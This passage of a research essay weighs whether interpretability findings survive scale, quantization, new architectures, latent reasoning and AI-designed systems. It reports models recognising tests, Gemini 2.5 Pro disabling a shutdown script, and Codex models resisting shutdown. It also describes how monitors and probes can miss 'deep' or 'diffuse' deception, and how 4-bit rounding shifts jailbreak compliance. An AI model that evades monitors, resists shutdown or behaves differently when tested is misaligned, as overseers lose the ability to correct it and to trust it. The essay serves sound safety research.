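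The large model has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs. Lieberum and colleagues found that 32 of the heads and 13 of the MLPs supplied 80% of the total positive direct effect on the right letter. Copying the outputs of these 45 components from one question into the model's run on another recovered most of the model's performance on the first question. The most interesting were the "correct letter" heads, which attend to the right answer's letter and raise its logit. These heads choose a letter using signals that the researchers could reduce to three dimensions without making the model worse at the task.

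The researchers had more trouble establishing what those three dimensions represent. They guessed that the heads pick out the Nth item in a list, which should work with any labels. Changing the punctuation or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss, their measure of prediction error. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that a slight change in the task's format reduced the performance of the identified components, which is true of the random letters but not of the other changes.

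The computation was manageable in 2023, but they say the study took months of intensive work. Lieberum and colleagues call this kind of analysis "very labor intensive", and describe their results as "relatively noisy and at times contradictory". They used only six subjects in which Chinchilla did particularly well. Their explanation covered only the last steps of the task, and they did not try to explain how the model identified the right answer.

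### From attribution graphs to swapped concepts

Two years later, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They said the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic added that understanding the circuits took a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph describes an imperfect replacement model, so the result does not mean that the researchers explained a quarter of what Claude 3.5 Haiku computes. Sparse autoencoders also leave errors, as the large loss of performance in GPT-4 showed.

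Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had a narrower aim. Instead of tracing a circuit, they looked for concepts that a model uses without mentioning them. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ tends to affect the final layer:

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*),

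where *t* is a position in the text and *t′* is the same position or a later one. The average covers a thousand prompts. Combining *J*_ℓ with the matrix that turns final vectors into logits gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Adding the "spider" direction, for example, makes the model more inclined to say "spider", either immediately or later.

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then swapped the activation's coordinates for "spider" and "ant". For example, an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" would now have 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", with the rest unchanged. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

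Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time on Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and 70% of the time on both Sonnet 4.5 and the largest model, Opus 4.5. The success rate therefore did not fall as model size increased.

Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, to check whether the "spider" direction might contain some of the answer "8". Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percentage points earlier in the network's depth than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

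They also tested whether the same direction works in different contexts. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent as expected. In a larger test, 76 of 192 swaps put the predicted answer first, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. The method worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present.

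The lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, although the researchers describe extensions to phrases. It also doesn't explain how the model gets from "spins webs" to "spider", or from "spider" to 8. And many computations don't depend on the directions it finds. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A monitor that relied on the lens could similarly miss harmful behavior that doesn't depend on these directions.

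The directions account for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations, but variance can be a poor measure of importance. The researchers represented a concept in another way and split that representation into the part the lens could describe, which contained only 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the first part alone put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in only 5%. A researcher could therefore account for most of the variance and still miss what matters for a particular task.

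### Networks trained to be easier to read

If ordinary networks are too tangled to explain, developers could train less tangled ones. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest, which were most of the network's weights, to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

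They trained the networks on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could do it well enough, while fixing all other activations at their averages. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

One circuit, which chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Understanding a circuit like this took about one researcher-day, but the researchers examined only three tasks by hand and chose circuits that looked simple.

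Another circuit decides whether a list inside another list needs two closing brackets or one. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. Since the average falls as the text gets longer, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. The explanation helped researchers find an unusual case, the kind Hendrycks and Hiscott worry that explanations miss.

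Setting more weights to zero makes a network easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights does better on both, but the researchers struggled to keep networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They say these sparse networks are extremely inefficient to train and run, and "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

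They therefore also tried training a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two networks' activations at each layer. The results are preliminary, and the sparse network may not reach its outputs by the same steps as the ordinary one.

Gao makes the wider case for this research in his post. He compares understanding a network's mechanisms to using a proper debugger, which can reveal several false assumptions at once, whereas printing out a few values reveals only a little at a time. He also thinks a deep understanding is more likely to remain useful when AI systems change. He doesn't expect sparse networks to scale to the most advanced models, but he hopes researchers would learn from a fully interpretable GPT-1 how to make an interpretable GPT-2, and so on.

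GPT-1 dates from 2018, so Gao's plan starts far behind current models. Amodei wrote in 2025 that AI was already ahead of interpretability and advancing very quickly. For Gao's approach to matter in time, researchers would have to catch up much faster than they have so far. Gao himself says that full understanding may not be possible.

### Handing over the labour

The most obvious way to speed up the work is to automate it, as Lieberum and colleagues asked for in 2023. Researchers no longer have to find circuits entirely by hand. In the OpenAI study, a pruning algorithm selected the nodes, and researchers then removed a few unnecessary ones and worked out what the others did.

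Language models can also write labels for components, but a plausible label may be wrong. Gao describes a test that could run without a person. Suppose a model labels a feature "text following a single quotation mark". The test uses the label to predict when the feature should be active, and replaces the real activations with those predictions. If the network performs as well as before, the label has captured what matters about the feature. A vague or mistaken label would make the network perform worse.

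Automating the labels doesn't help if the components have no simple meaning. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse networks can be explained individually, but that this is not true of ordinary networks. Automation would therefore solve the labour problem much more easily in sparse networks than in the ordinary networks that companies use.

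Researchers might also save work by reusing findings from small models on large ones, if similar features and circuits recur across tasks and models. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) discusses this idea, called the universality hypothesis. The bracket error is a small piece of evidence for the hypothesis because it appeared in both sparse and ordinary networks. But the copy-suppression heads in the Pythia models were much weaker in the largest model than in the smallest, so researchers need to measure even a recurring mechanism again.

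Some researchers want to automate the whole process. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, proposes an agent that would take a person's correction in ordinary language, find the features or circuits responsible for the error, and choose a way to edit them. This is still only a plan. Hase and colleagues found that locating a fact didn't help them choose where to edit it, and the agent would have to deal with the same problem.

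Automated safety research is also not necessarily interpretability research. An AI system that made a model more honest by trying thousands of training recipes could be very useful, but researchers would not understand the model any better.

### Whether the explained share is rising

The published figures measure different things, so they don't show a trend. Attribution graphs gave Anthropic's researchers insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, while 70% of the concept swaps worked on Opus 4.5. These rates aren't comparable, because swapping a known concept is much easier than explaining a whole answer. Similarly, the loss of performance in GPT-4 can't be compared with the loss that Bushnaq and colleagues measured in their small model, because the first experiment replaced one layer's activations and the second decomposed the weight matrices throughout the model.

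A fair comparison would use the same method on models of different sizes from one family, with equal researcher-hours for each. The researchers would choose prompts at random, since so much of the existing evidence comes from tasks that looked promising. They would then use each explanation to predict the effects of interventions not used to build it. If the share of correct predictions fell as the models grew, or if the larger models needed more researcher-hours to match the smaller ones, that would support the critics. Repeating the test on each new generation would also show whether the methods were improving faster than the models were becoming harder to explain.

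The tests would have to be strict enough to leave room for progress but not so strict that every technique fails. Gao says that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest measures his field can devise, so researchers use weaker ones. He thinks they should gradually adopt stricter measures, but a more rigorous result may look no more impressive than an older one, which gives researchers less incentive to switch. A score above zero on one of the strongest measures would be good evidence of progress.

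Explaining a larger share of each new model's abilities might not be enough, because the number of unexplained abilities could still grow. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. Suppose researchers can explain 20 of a model's 100 abilities, and later 300 of its successor's 1,000. The explained share has risen from 20% to 30%, but the number of unexplained abilities has grown from 80 to 700. The researchers could monitor the new model for more kinds of misbehaviour, but they would find it harder to show that none of the unexplained abilities was dangerous.

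## What happens when the architecture or the surrounding system changes

Researchers can narrow that gap only if their tools still work on the next model. The causal-mechanistic paradigm assumes that they will, according to premise 2. Premise 4 is that more capable systems will prove this assumption wrong or break the link between known structure and safety. Farr and his co-authors describe several changes of substrate that might do so, from new software around an existing model to AI systems that redesign themselves.

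### What a substrate is

Farr and his co-authors provisionally define a substrate as the programmable environment in which a system is implemented. They explain this using the three levels at which the neuroscientist David Marr analysed information-processing systems in 1982. "Substrate" covers the lower two, the algorithmic and implementation levels. Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level, it adds prices. At the algorithmic level, it adds them by a particular method, such as working in base 10, and at the implementation level, gears or chips carry out that method. A language model predicts the next token at the computational level, the transformer is its algorithm, and physical processors run it.

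Programs often move between substrates more easily than people's understanding of them does. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, can in principle run any program a laptop can. But someone who had learnt to debug a program on the grid would be little help debugging it on the laptop. Farr and his co-authors expect interpretability to have the same problem, because carrying an insight from one substrate to another takes skilled work each time.

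In 2026, participants in an AI Safety Camp project that continued this research proposed a formal definition with four parts, (*L*, ⟦·⟧, *R*, *O*). The table applies this definition to a network with 3 billion weights stored in two number formats.

| Part | Meaning | 16-bit copy | 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, *L* | The expressions the system accepts, here the input tokens and the weights | Each weight is a 16-bit number | Each weight takes one of 16 values available to its group |
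| Semantics map, ⟦·⟧ | A function from expressions to behaviour | Yields certain next-token probabilities | Yields slightly different ones |
| Resource profile, *R* | Limits on memory, time, energy and precision | About 6 GB of weights | About 1.7 GB |
| Observable interface, *O* | What an evaluator can see | For example, answers to a benchmark | The same |

The last row matters for safety because two copies can behave alike through one interface but differently through another. A developer who tests only general ability might not notice that the smaller copy refuses different requests than the larger one does.

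The project also proposes a similarity score, which is 1 if two substrates can produce exactly the same behaviours and 0 if they share none. The score depends heavily on what counts as behaviour. The Clock and Pizza networks score 0 if behaviour includes their logits and 1 if it includes only their final answers.

### Rounding the weights

Many people who run a chat model on a laptop or phone use a copy whose weights have been quantized from 16 bits to 4. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. In one test, Kaya began the model's reply to a harmful request with a few compliant words. The original Qwen2.5-3B then produced harmful content in 18.0% of cases, and its 4-bit copy did so in 24.2%. In another test, the models received jailbreak prompts and began their own replies. Llama-3.2-3B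 complied with 45.0% of the prompts, and its 4-bit copy with 34.8%. But the copy also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm. The third model showed no significant shift in either test.

Kaya then asked whether these shifts came from the size of the rounding error or from its pattern. The 4-bit copy computes with *W* + *E*, where *W* is the original weights and *E* is the rounding error. Kaya built versions with *W* + *aE* for several values of *a*, and others with random errors as large as *E*. The random errors moved behaviour in both directions, and their effects averaged close to zero. Scaling the real error changed behaviour almost linearly, by 4.6 percentage points per unit of *a* for Qwen and −7.2 for Llama. At *a* = ½, Llama predicted text almost as well as before, but its jailbreak compliance had already fallen by 5.8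 percentage points. The prediction-quality checks that many people rely on can therefore miss a change in safety behaviour. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) describes similar earlier findings, in which quantization erased safety training while the models still predicted text well.

Refusal in these models depends largely on a single direction in the residual stream, so movement along it might predict the shifts in behaviour. Earlier work that Kaya cites found that the direction itself barely moved under two other kinds of quantization. Kaya measured how far each altered version pushed the activations along it. In the 4-bit copies, the activations shifted as expected, towards compliance in Qwen and towards refusal in Llama. But Qwen's shifted even further in the jailbreak test, where its behaviour did not change significantly. The correlation between this movement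 and the change in behaviour was −0.44 across 15 versions of Qwen, which was not statistically significant, and −0.54 across 14 versions of Llama, which was just significant.

This result counts more against reliability of extrapolation than against fixity of structure. The direction could still be measured, but the measurement did not reliably show what the model would do. The evidence is narrow, since the models had only 3 to 4 billion parameters, the analysis was correlational, and a single direction falls far short of a full account of refusal. Behavioural testing worked better, because Kaya could run the same prompts on every copy and count the refusals.

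### Whether the concept is too broad to test

Farr's project applies "substrate" to architectures, number formats, the software around a model, and LayerNorm, because of its part in self-repair. Its members also say the definition repeats at every level, so one researcher's system is another's substrate. Using the term this broadly makes it easy to explain any result afterwards. Researchers can say the substrate changed whenever a finding fails to carry over, and that it didn't change in a way that matters whenever one does.

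The formal definition does not remove this problem, and it can be hard to apply. For example, rounding the weights changes both the language, which includes the weights, and the resource profile, which includes numerical precision. The definition is more useful as a checklist of what to record when someone claims that two deployments run the same model.

To test a claim about substrates, someone has to say in advance which change she means, which finding should survive it, and what would count as failure. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* points to an existing theory of such questions, which Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim call transportability. Suppose that suppressing a feature prevents 60% of a model's bad replies to coding prompts and 20% of those to chat prompts, and that coding accounts for three-quarters of the bad replies in the tests. The overall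 effect is 50%. If coding accounts for only a quarter of them in a new deployment, the team can calculate the new effect without another experiment:

*P*\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) · *P*\*(*z*) = 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 30%,

where *y* is prevention, *x* is the suppression, *z* is the kind of prompt, and the asterisk marks the new deployment. The calculation works because only the mix of prompts has changed. If the developer retrains the model or replaces its architecture, the 60% and the 20% may change too, and the feature may no longer exist. The team then has to measure again. Stated this way, the worry about substrates becomes a series of separate empirical questions, and the answers need not all be the same.

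### New tools around an unchanged model

In the mildest change that Farr and his co-authors consider, a developer gives the network a memory, a web browser or a program that calls it repeatedly until it finishes a task. The network's structure stays fixed, so the threat is to reliability of extrapolation. A correct account of the network may no longer explain much about the whole system. In their hypothetical example, a team has good probes for detecting plans and goals in a model's activations. The model then starts keeping its plans in an external memory, and the probes stop responding.

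That is conjecture, and the probes would probably still be somewhat useful. A plan in a file does nothing until the model reads it, and reading it puts it back into the activations. But the model might read only the next step, such as "copy this folder", which looks harmless without the rest. A developer could measure how much the memory weakens the probes by giving the model the same tasks with and without it and comparing how often the probes find plans she knows are there. She can also read the file, which is much easier than reading activations.

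### Other transformers

Farr and his co-authors worry more about new architectures, which threaten fixity of structure. But a finding may not carry over even when the architecture stays the same.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied four simple tasks in Pythia models, using copies saved throughout training. In the 160-million-parameter model, a head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of text and abruptly stopped being one after about 30 billion. Another head, in layer 5, predicted the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", but lost this role late in training as a head in layer 11 took it on more strongly. The model's performance on the tasks hardly changed while these heads switched roles.

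The researchers then checked whether the algorithm for the Mary-and-John task had changed along with the heads. For each stage of the algorithm, they calculated

importance = (effect of ablating the expected heads) / (effect of ablating all heads that could feed into this stage).

The scores were generally above 50% once the circuit had formed, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the answer. They did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles. Models with up to 2.8 billion parameters used much the same algorithm, although the 160-million-parameter model lacked a type of head found in the others. Larger models had larger circuits, whose membership tended to be more stable.

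A monitor on the layer 4 head would therefore have been correct when installed but useless later, without any visible problem in the model's answers. This is fragility as defined earlier, and ordinary training was enough to cause it. A description of the algorithm would have remained accurate, but a team monitoring it would have had to find the heads again. Tigges and colleagues studied only one family of models, and they warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

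What carries over can also be something other than a component's location or function. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which components of two models might correspond:

- **Functional:** they do the same job.
- **Developmental:** they appear at the same point in training.
- **Positional:** they are in the same place, such as the middle layers.
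- **Relational:** they interact with other components in the same way.
- **Configurational:** they occupy the same region of weight space or activation space.

Trott tried two of these on heads that attend to the previous token, using four sizes of Pythia model and nine training runs of each. Such heads appeared after roughly 2 billion tokens in all four sizes, and a single curve for their development explained 95% of the variation. Their position was much less predictable: in the smallest model, they could end up in layer 3 or layer 4, depending only on the random starting point. Trott measured where the heads attend but not what they contribute to the output. He also chose these heads because they are simple, so a safety team can't assume that a mechanism for deception would be as regular.

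### From transformers to Mamba

Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao released in December 2023, is the best-studied recent alternative to the transformer. It has no attention heads. Each layer keeps a running state *h*, which it updates at every token:

*h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ, and *y*ₜ = *C*ₜ*h*ₜ.

Here *x*ₜ is the layer's input and *y*ₜ its output. The model recomputes *A*, *B* and *C* at each token, so it can keep some information and discard the rest. A researcher trying to find which earlier word affected the output has no attention pattern to examine.

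Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed that one can calculate such a pattern anyway. Substituting each state into the next gives the weight of an earlier input *j* in the output at *t*:

αₜⱼ = *C*ₜ(*A*ₜ*A*ₜ₋₁ … *A*ⱼ₊₁)*B*ⱼ.

For example, if the state is a single number, *A* is always 0.5, and *B* and *C* are 1, then the current input has a weight of 1, the previous one 0.5, and the one three places back 0.125. Like attention weights, these weights determine how much each input contributes to the output, but they don't have to add up to 1.

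The transformer tools still needed changes. Mamba produces about a thousand times as many of these attention patterns as a comparable transformer, so Ali and colleagues averaged them within each layer. One method combined attention with gradients, and they had to take the gradients from a different place because a Mamba layer has steps that a transformer lacks. The adapted tools scored about as well on Mamba as the originals did on transformers.

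This success came only about three months after Mamba's release. But these tools show which inputs mattered, which is much less than finding a circuit. Later work has gone further. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) cites studies that steered Mamba with methods developed for transformers, and studies that searched for circuits the two architectures share. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) reports that almost all sparse autoencoder features from Mamba had counterparts in a Pythia transformer, and concludes that circuit analysis and steering will probably transfer. However, the study looked for counterparts to Mamba's 12,288 features among 32,768 from Pythia, and a larger set makes a match more likely.

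Progress since then has been slower. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) still finds few thorough studies of how to explain Mamba models. Barez and colleagues list basic questions that transformer research has not addressed, such as how recurrent models store information in their states and how to trace a cause from one state to the next. They also say researchers lack a mechanistic understanding of diffusion models. Progress may have slowed partly because Mamba did not displace the transformer, so fewer people had reason to study it. An architecture that the leading companies adopted would attract much more research.

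### Models that reason without words

A smaller change to the transformer, called latent reasoning, could matter more for safety. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for misbehaviour. A latent reasoning model instead feeds its final vector back in as the next input at each reasoning step, so developers have no written reasoning to read.

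In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) examined two methods for training latent reasoning models, using GPT-2 small and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answers when the researchers removed the hidden reasoning. The hidden steps are therefore unlikely to have been doing anything essential on these puzzles, although earlier work had credited them with searching several paths at once.

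On arithmetic problems, the models did need the hidden vectors. The researchers converted each vector into its ten most likely tokens and looked for the steps of a correct solution. One problem asks how long someone spends on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The numbers 30, 40 and 70 appeared in the hidden vectors, in that order. Across the four models, the researchers found a full solution for 65–93% of correct answers, while solutions to other problems turned up in at most 8%. In these tests, the search could also take numbers from the question itself. When it couldn't, the rate of full solutions for three of the models fell to between 8% and 17%.

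A simple tool for transformers worked on models that one might have expected to be opaque. But both methods train the model on written solutions, which may have taught it to keep its hidden steps close to words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say that the tool may fail on models that learn latent reasoning in other ways, and that finding a solution in the vectors doesn't prove that the model used it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) supports the second warning, because it found that patterns earlier researchers had attributed to latent reasoning also appeared in models without the recurrent step, and even in untrained ones.

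Interventions can help here. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) calls ablation and patching broadly applicable to hidden reasoning steps, and *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that researchers could steer the hidden vectors in models with up to 8 billion parameters. So far, then, the paradigm's methods still work after this change. A team that relied on reading the model's written reasoning would have lost all its evidence, so the behavioural method is more fragile in this case.

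### Architectures designed with AI

If AI systems do more of the research, they may come up with architectures that people find harder to understand. Farr and his co-authors fear that interpretability researchers would be left working on outdated models. Such architectures are another threat to fixity of structure, and AI already does some of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though people supervise this work and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes an automated "research intern" that handles well-defined tasks of a few days while people set the priorities.

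These figures don't show that architectures have become less legible, because most code at an AI company has nothing to do with the design of the network, and an AI system can write an ordinary transformer. A better test would give researchers equal time to explain networks of similar ability, some designed by people and some by AI. The same AI systems could also help researchers adapt their interpretability tools.

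Farr and his co-authors support their fear with a 1996 experiment by Adrian Thompson. He used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the best of many random designs, to configure a programmable chip to distinguish two audio tones. The circuit worked, but some of the parts it needed were not connected to the path from input to output. They apparently influenced neighbouring parts through electromagnetic effects, which digital designers normally try to suppress.

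Thompson's chip is a hard case for anyone who infers the causal graph from a design, as interpretability researchers do from a network's code. Disabling parts of the chip revealed a cause that its diagram left out. The code is a more reliable guide for a neural network on ordinary digital hardware, because engineers have gone to great lengths to make the hardware do what the code specifies. If AI systems began designing analogue hardware for speed, researchers could no longer rely on the code to list every connection, and would have to discover the causal graph by experiment, as biologists do.

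### Systems that modify themselves

A system that could change its own architecture or training would threaten fixity most directly, since an explanation of it might become outdated while it was running. No evidence in this debate comes from a system that redesigns itself in use. Farr and his co-authors offer in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, as a very basic case. But in-context learning doesn't change the model's weights, and induction heads, which may contribute to it, are among the components researchers understand best.

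Anthropic's finding that features often changed their effects during post-training is more relevant, although in that case the developer changed the model. A developer can stop after each stage of training and retest the monitors. If a system modified itself continuously, the developer would have to retest them while it ran or forbid some of the modifications.

The most worrying version is "deep deception", in which training or monitoring stops a model from deceiving in one way, but the model reaches the same end through internal processes its monitors do not recognise. This threatens both assumptions. Bailey and colleagues' finding, described earlier, suggests deep deception is possible. But Farr and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was contrived, and it remains conjecture that a model would do this unprompted.

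### Behaviour spread over several systems

In "diffuse deception", each of several AI systems holds only a harmless-looking part of a deception, so an examination of any one of them finds nothing wrong. Even if every network kept its structure and had a correct explanation, the safety of each part would not establish the safety of the whole. Some evidence supports a simpler version, in which a person has the harmful aim and coordinates the work. In 2024, Erik Jones and colleagues showed that a person could combine two models to obtain insecure code without jailbreaking either. Farr and his co-authors are forecasting when they describe AI systems doing this by themselves, or exploiting weak points in companies and laws.

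Researchers could still treat each model as a component and each message as a variable, then alter messages and record what the group does. They might run into self-repair again. They would also need access to every system involved, which a company is unlikely to have once its model interacts with other companies' models.

### How much time safety can afford

Defenders of the paradigm can say that its central idea doesn't depend on transformers. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2025) describes activation patching, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and steering in one mathematical language. That language applies to any system with internal variables that a researcher can set, so it covers Mamba's running state as easily as an attention head. This is a good answer to the charge that a new architecture would make the approach meaningless. But the theory doesn't supply the simple causal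 model or identify which activations match its variables. Researchers have to find both again for each system, which takes most of the effort.

Automation might make this repetition easy. Trott considers the objection that nobody needs a theory of what carries over between models if software can find the circuits in each new one. He replies that such a theory would still help researchers describe and compare what they found. That is a good reason for scientists to want the theory, but a safety team could do without it if the search were fast and reliable enough.

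How quickly the tools must be adapted to a new architecture depends on when the work starts. Suppose that adapting them takes nine months. If a company's own researchers began when it settled on the design, six months before release, the model would be in use for three months before the tools were ready. Outsiders who have to wait for the weights would need the full nine months after getting them. The company could also delay the release by three months, but this would put it at a disadvantage if its competitors didn't wait.

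The company has to do this work only once if it keeps the architecture for several generations, as companies have mostly done with the transformer. If it adopted a new architecture every six months, a team that needed nine months to adapt its tools to each one would fall further behind every time. Fixity of structure therefore holds only if researchers adapt their tools faster than developers change the architecture. The first tools for Mamba took about three months, but two and a half years later researchers still can't say in general how such a model stores what it remembers. The early tools might be enough for a team that wants to flag suspicious answers, but a team that wants to show that a model has no hidden mechanism for deception would have to wait for more complete ones.

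## What critics propose instead

Critics of the causal-mechanistic paradigm, and some of the researchers who helped build it, have proposed methods that depend less on a model's structure. A safety team could look to these methods if it can't rebuild its tools in time for each new architecture. They weaken the assumption of fixity of structure, reliability of extrapolation, or both, but they usually introduce a similar assumption elsewhere.

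### Pragmatic interpretability

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend that researchers start from a real safety goal, choose a measurable "proxy task" on today's models, and try the simplest methods first. They recommend this partly because self-repair keeps causal interventions from giving clean results. Farr's case also includes this point.

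Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had fallen to zero because it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although the field had invested far more in them. Nanda and colleagues doubt that the direction also contained something that caused misbehaviour by itself, but they say researchers have to check.

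Another investigation didn't use the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they added an instruction that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. This is causal evidence about behaviour, like the developer's experiment with deadlines in the first section. The result may not apply to other models, since Palisade, a research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

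Nanda and colleagues now include both kinds of work in their scope, under the slogan "mechanistic OR interpretability". Only the last cell of this table falls outside it.

| | Aims to understand the model | Has another aim |
|---|---|---|
| Uses internals | Tracing a circuit | Suppressing test recognition; monitoring for misuse with probes |
| Uses only inputs and outputs | Reading the model's written reasoning | Ordinary training for better performance |

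Pragmatic interpretability keeps the paradigm's interventions and its demand for falsifiable predictions, but drops the requirement to rebuild a precise explanation from components. Nanda and colleagues think that some legible structure in networks drives the most important behaviour, alongside a long tail of messy heuristics that they are content to leave unexplained. That is reasonable for detecting misbehaviour, but a team that wants to show a model is safe can't ignore those heuristics.

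Researchers can choose new methods for each new model, so the approach doesn't need today's circuits to persist in later models. But it relies on a forecast that the first truly dangerous systems will look roughly like current language models. Researchers also still have to extrapolate from success on the proxy task to success on the real goal. Nanda and colleagues point out that a lie detector could score very well on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", yet miss strategic deception. It is harder to predict when a detector will fail if nobody knows why it works.

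One commenter objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, let alone within ten years. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from smaller improvements. Nanda and colleagues want some researchers to keep doing open-ended science, but they think too many already prefer it. Farr, commenting as mfatt, compares mechanistic interpretability to criminology, which studies the deeper causes of crime, and more practical interpretability to crime science, which tries to predict and prevent it. A police force can use crime science effectively without a theory of why people steal, but it may be unprepared when thieves change their methods.

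### Models that describe activations

Researchers can also train one model to describe another's activations in ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the tool Anthropic used to turn Mythos Preview's activations into text. The tool consists of two modified copies of the model under study, and training repeats these steps.

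1. Researchers record an activation *h* from one layer of the original model.
2. The first copy, the activation verbalizer, receives *h* in place of a word and writes a description.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an estimate *ĥ*.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

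FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The researchers first train the copies on summaries of the text that produced each activation, which gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score doesn't directly reward true or even readable descriptions. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalizers began to write garbled text while their scores improved. The two copies could also develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the copies probably rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

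The descriptions have led to discoveries that researchers could check in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker from early on, and the researchers then found training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In another experiment, the descriptions suggested that the model was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, edited related words, and used the reconstructor to turn the edits into a steering direction, which changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

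Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions indicated awareness of being tested for 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, but for less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. In a version of the earlier auditing game, an AI auditor with the tool found a model's hidden motivation in 12–15% of attempts without seeing the training data that had caused it. This was an improvement over auditors with other tools, who succeeded less than 3% of the time, but most of the audits still failed.

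Some descriptions are false. The one for the rhyme mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. But they could check only claims about the text, because there is no record of the model's reasoning to check the other claims against. The method therefore relies on extrapolation too, since researchers have to assume that signs of accuracy in claims about the text also indicate accuracy in claims about reasoning.

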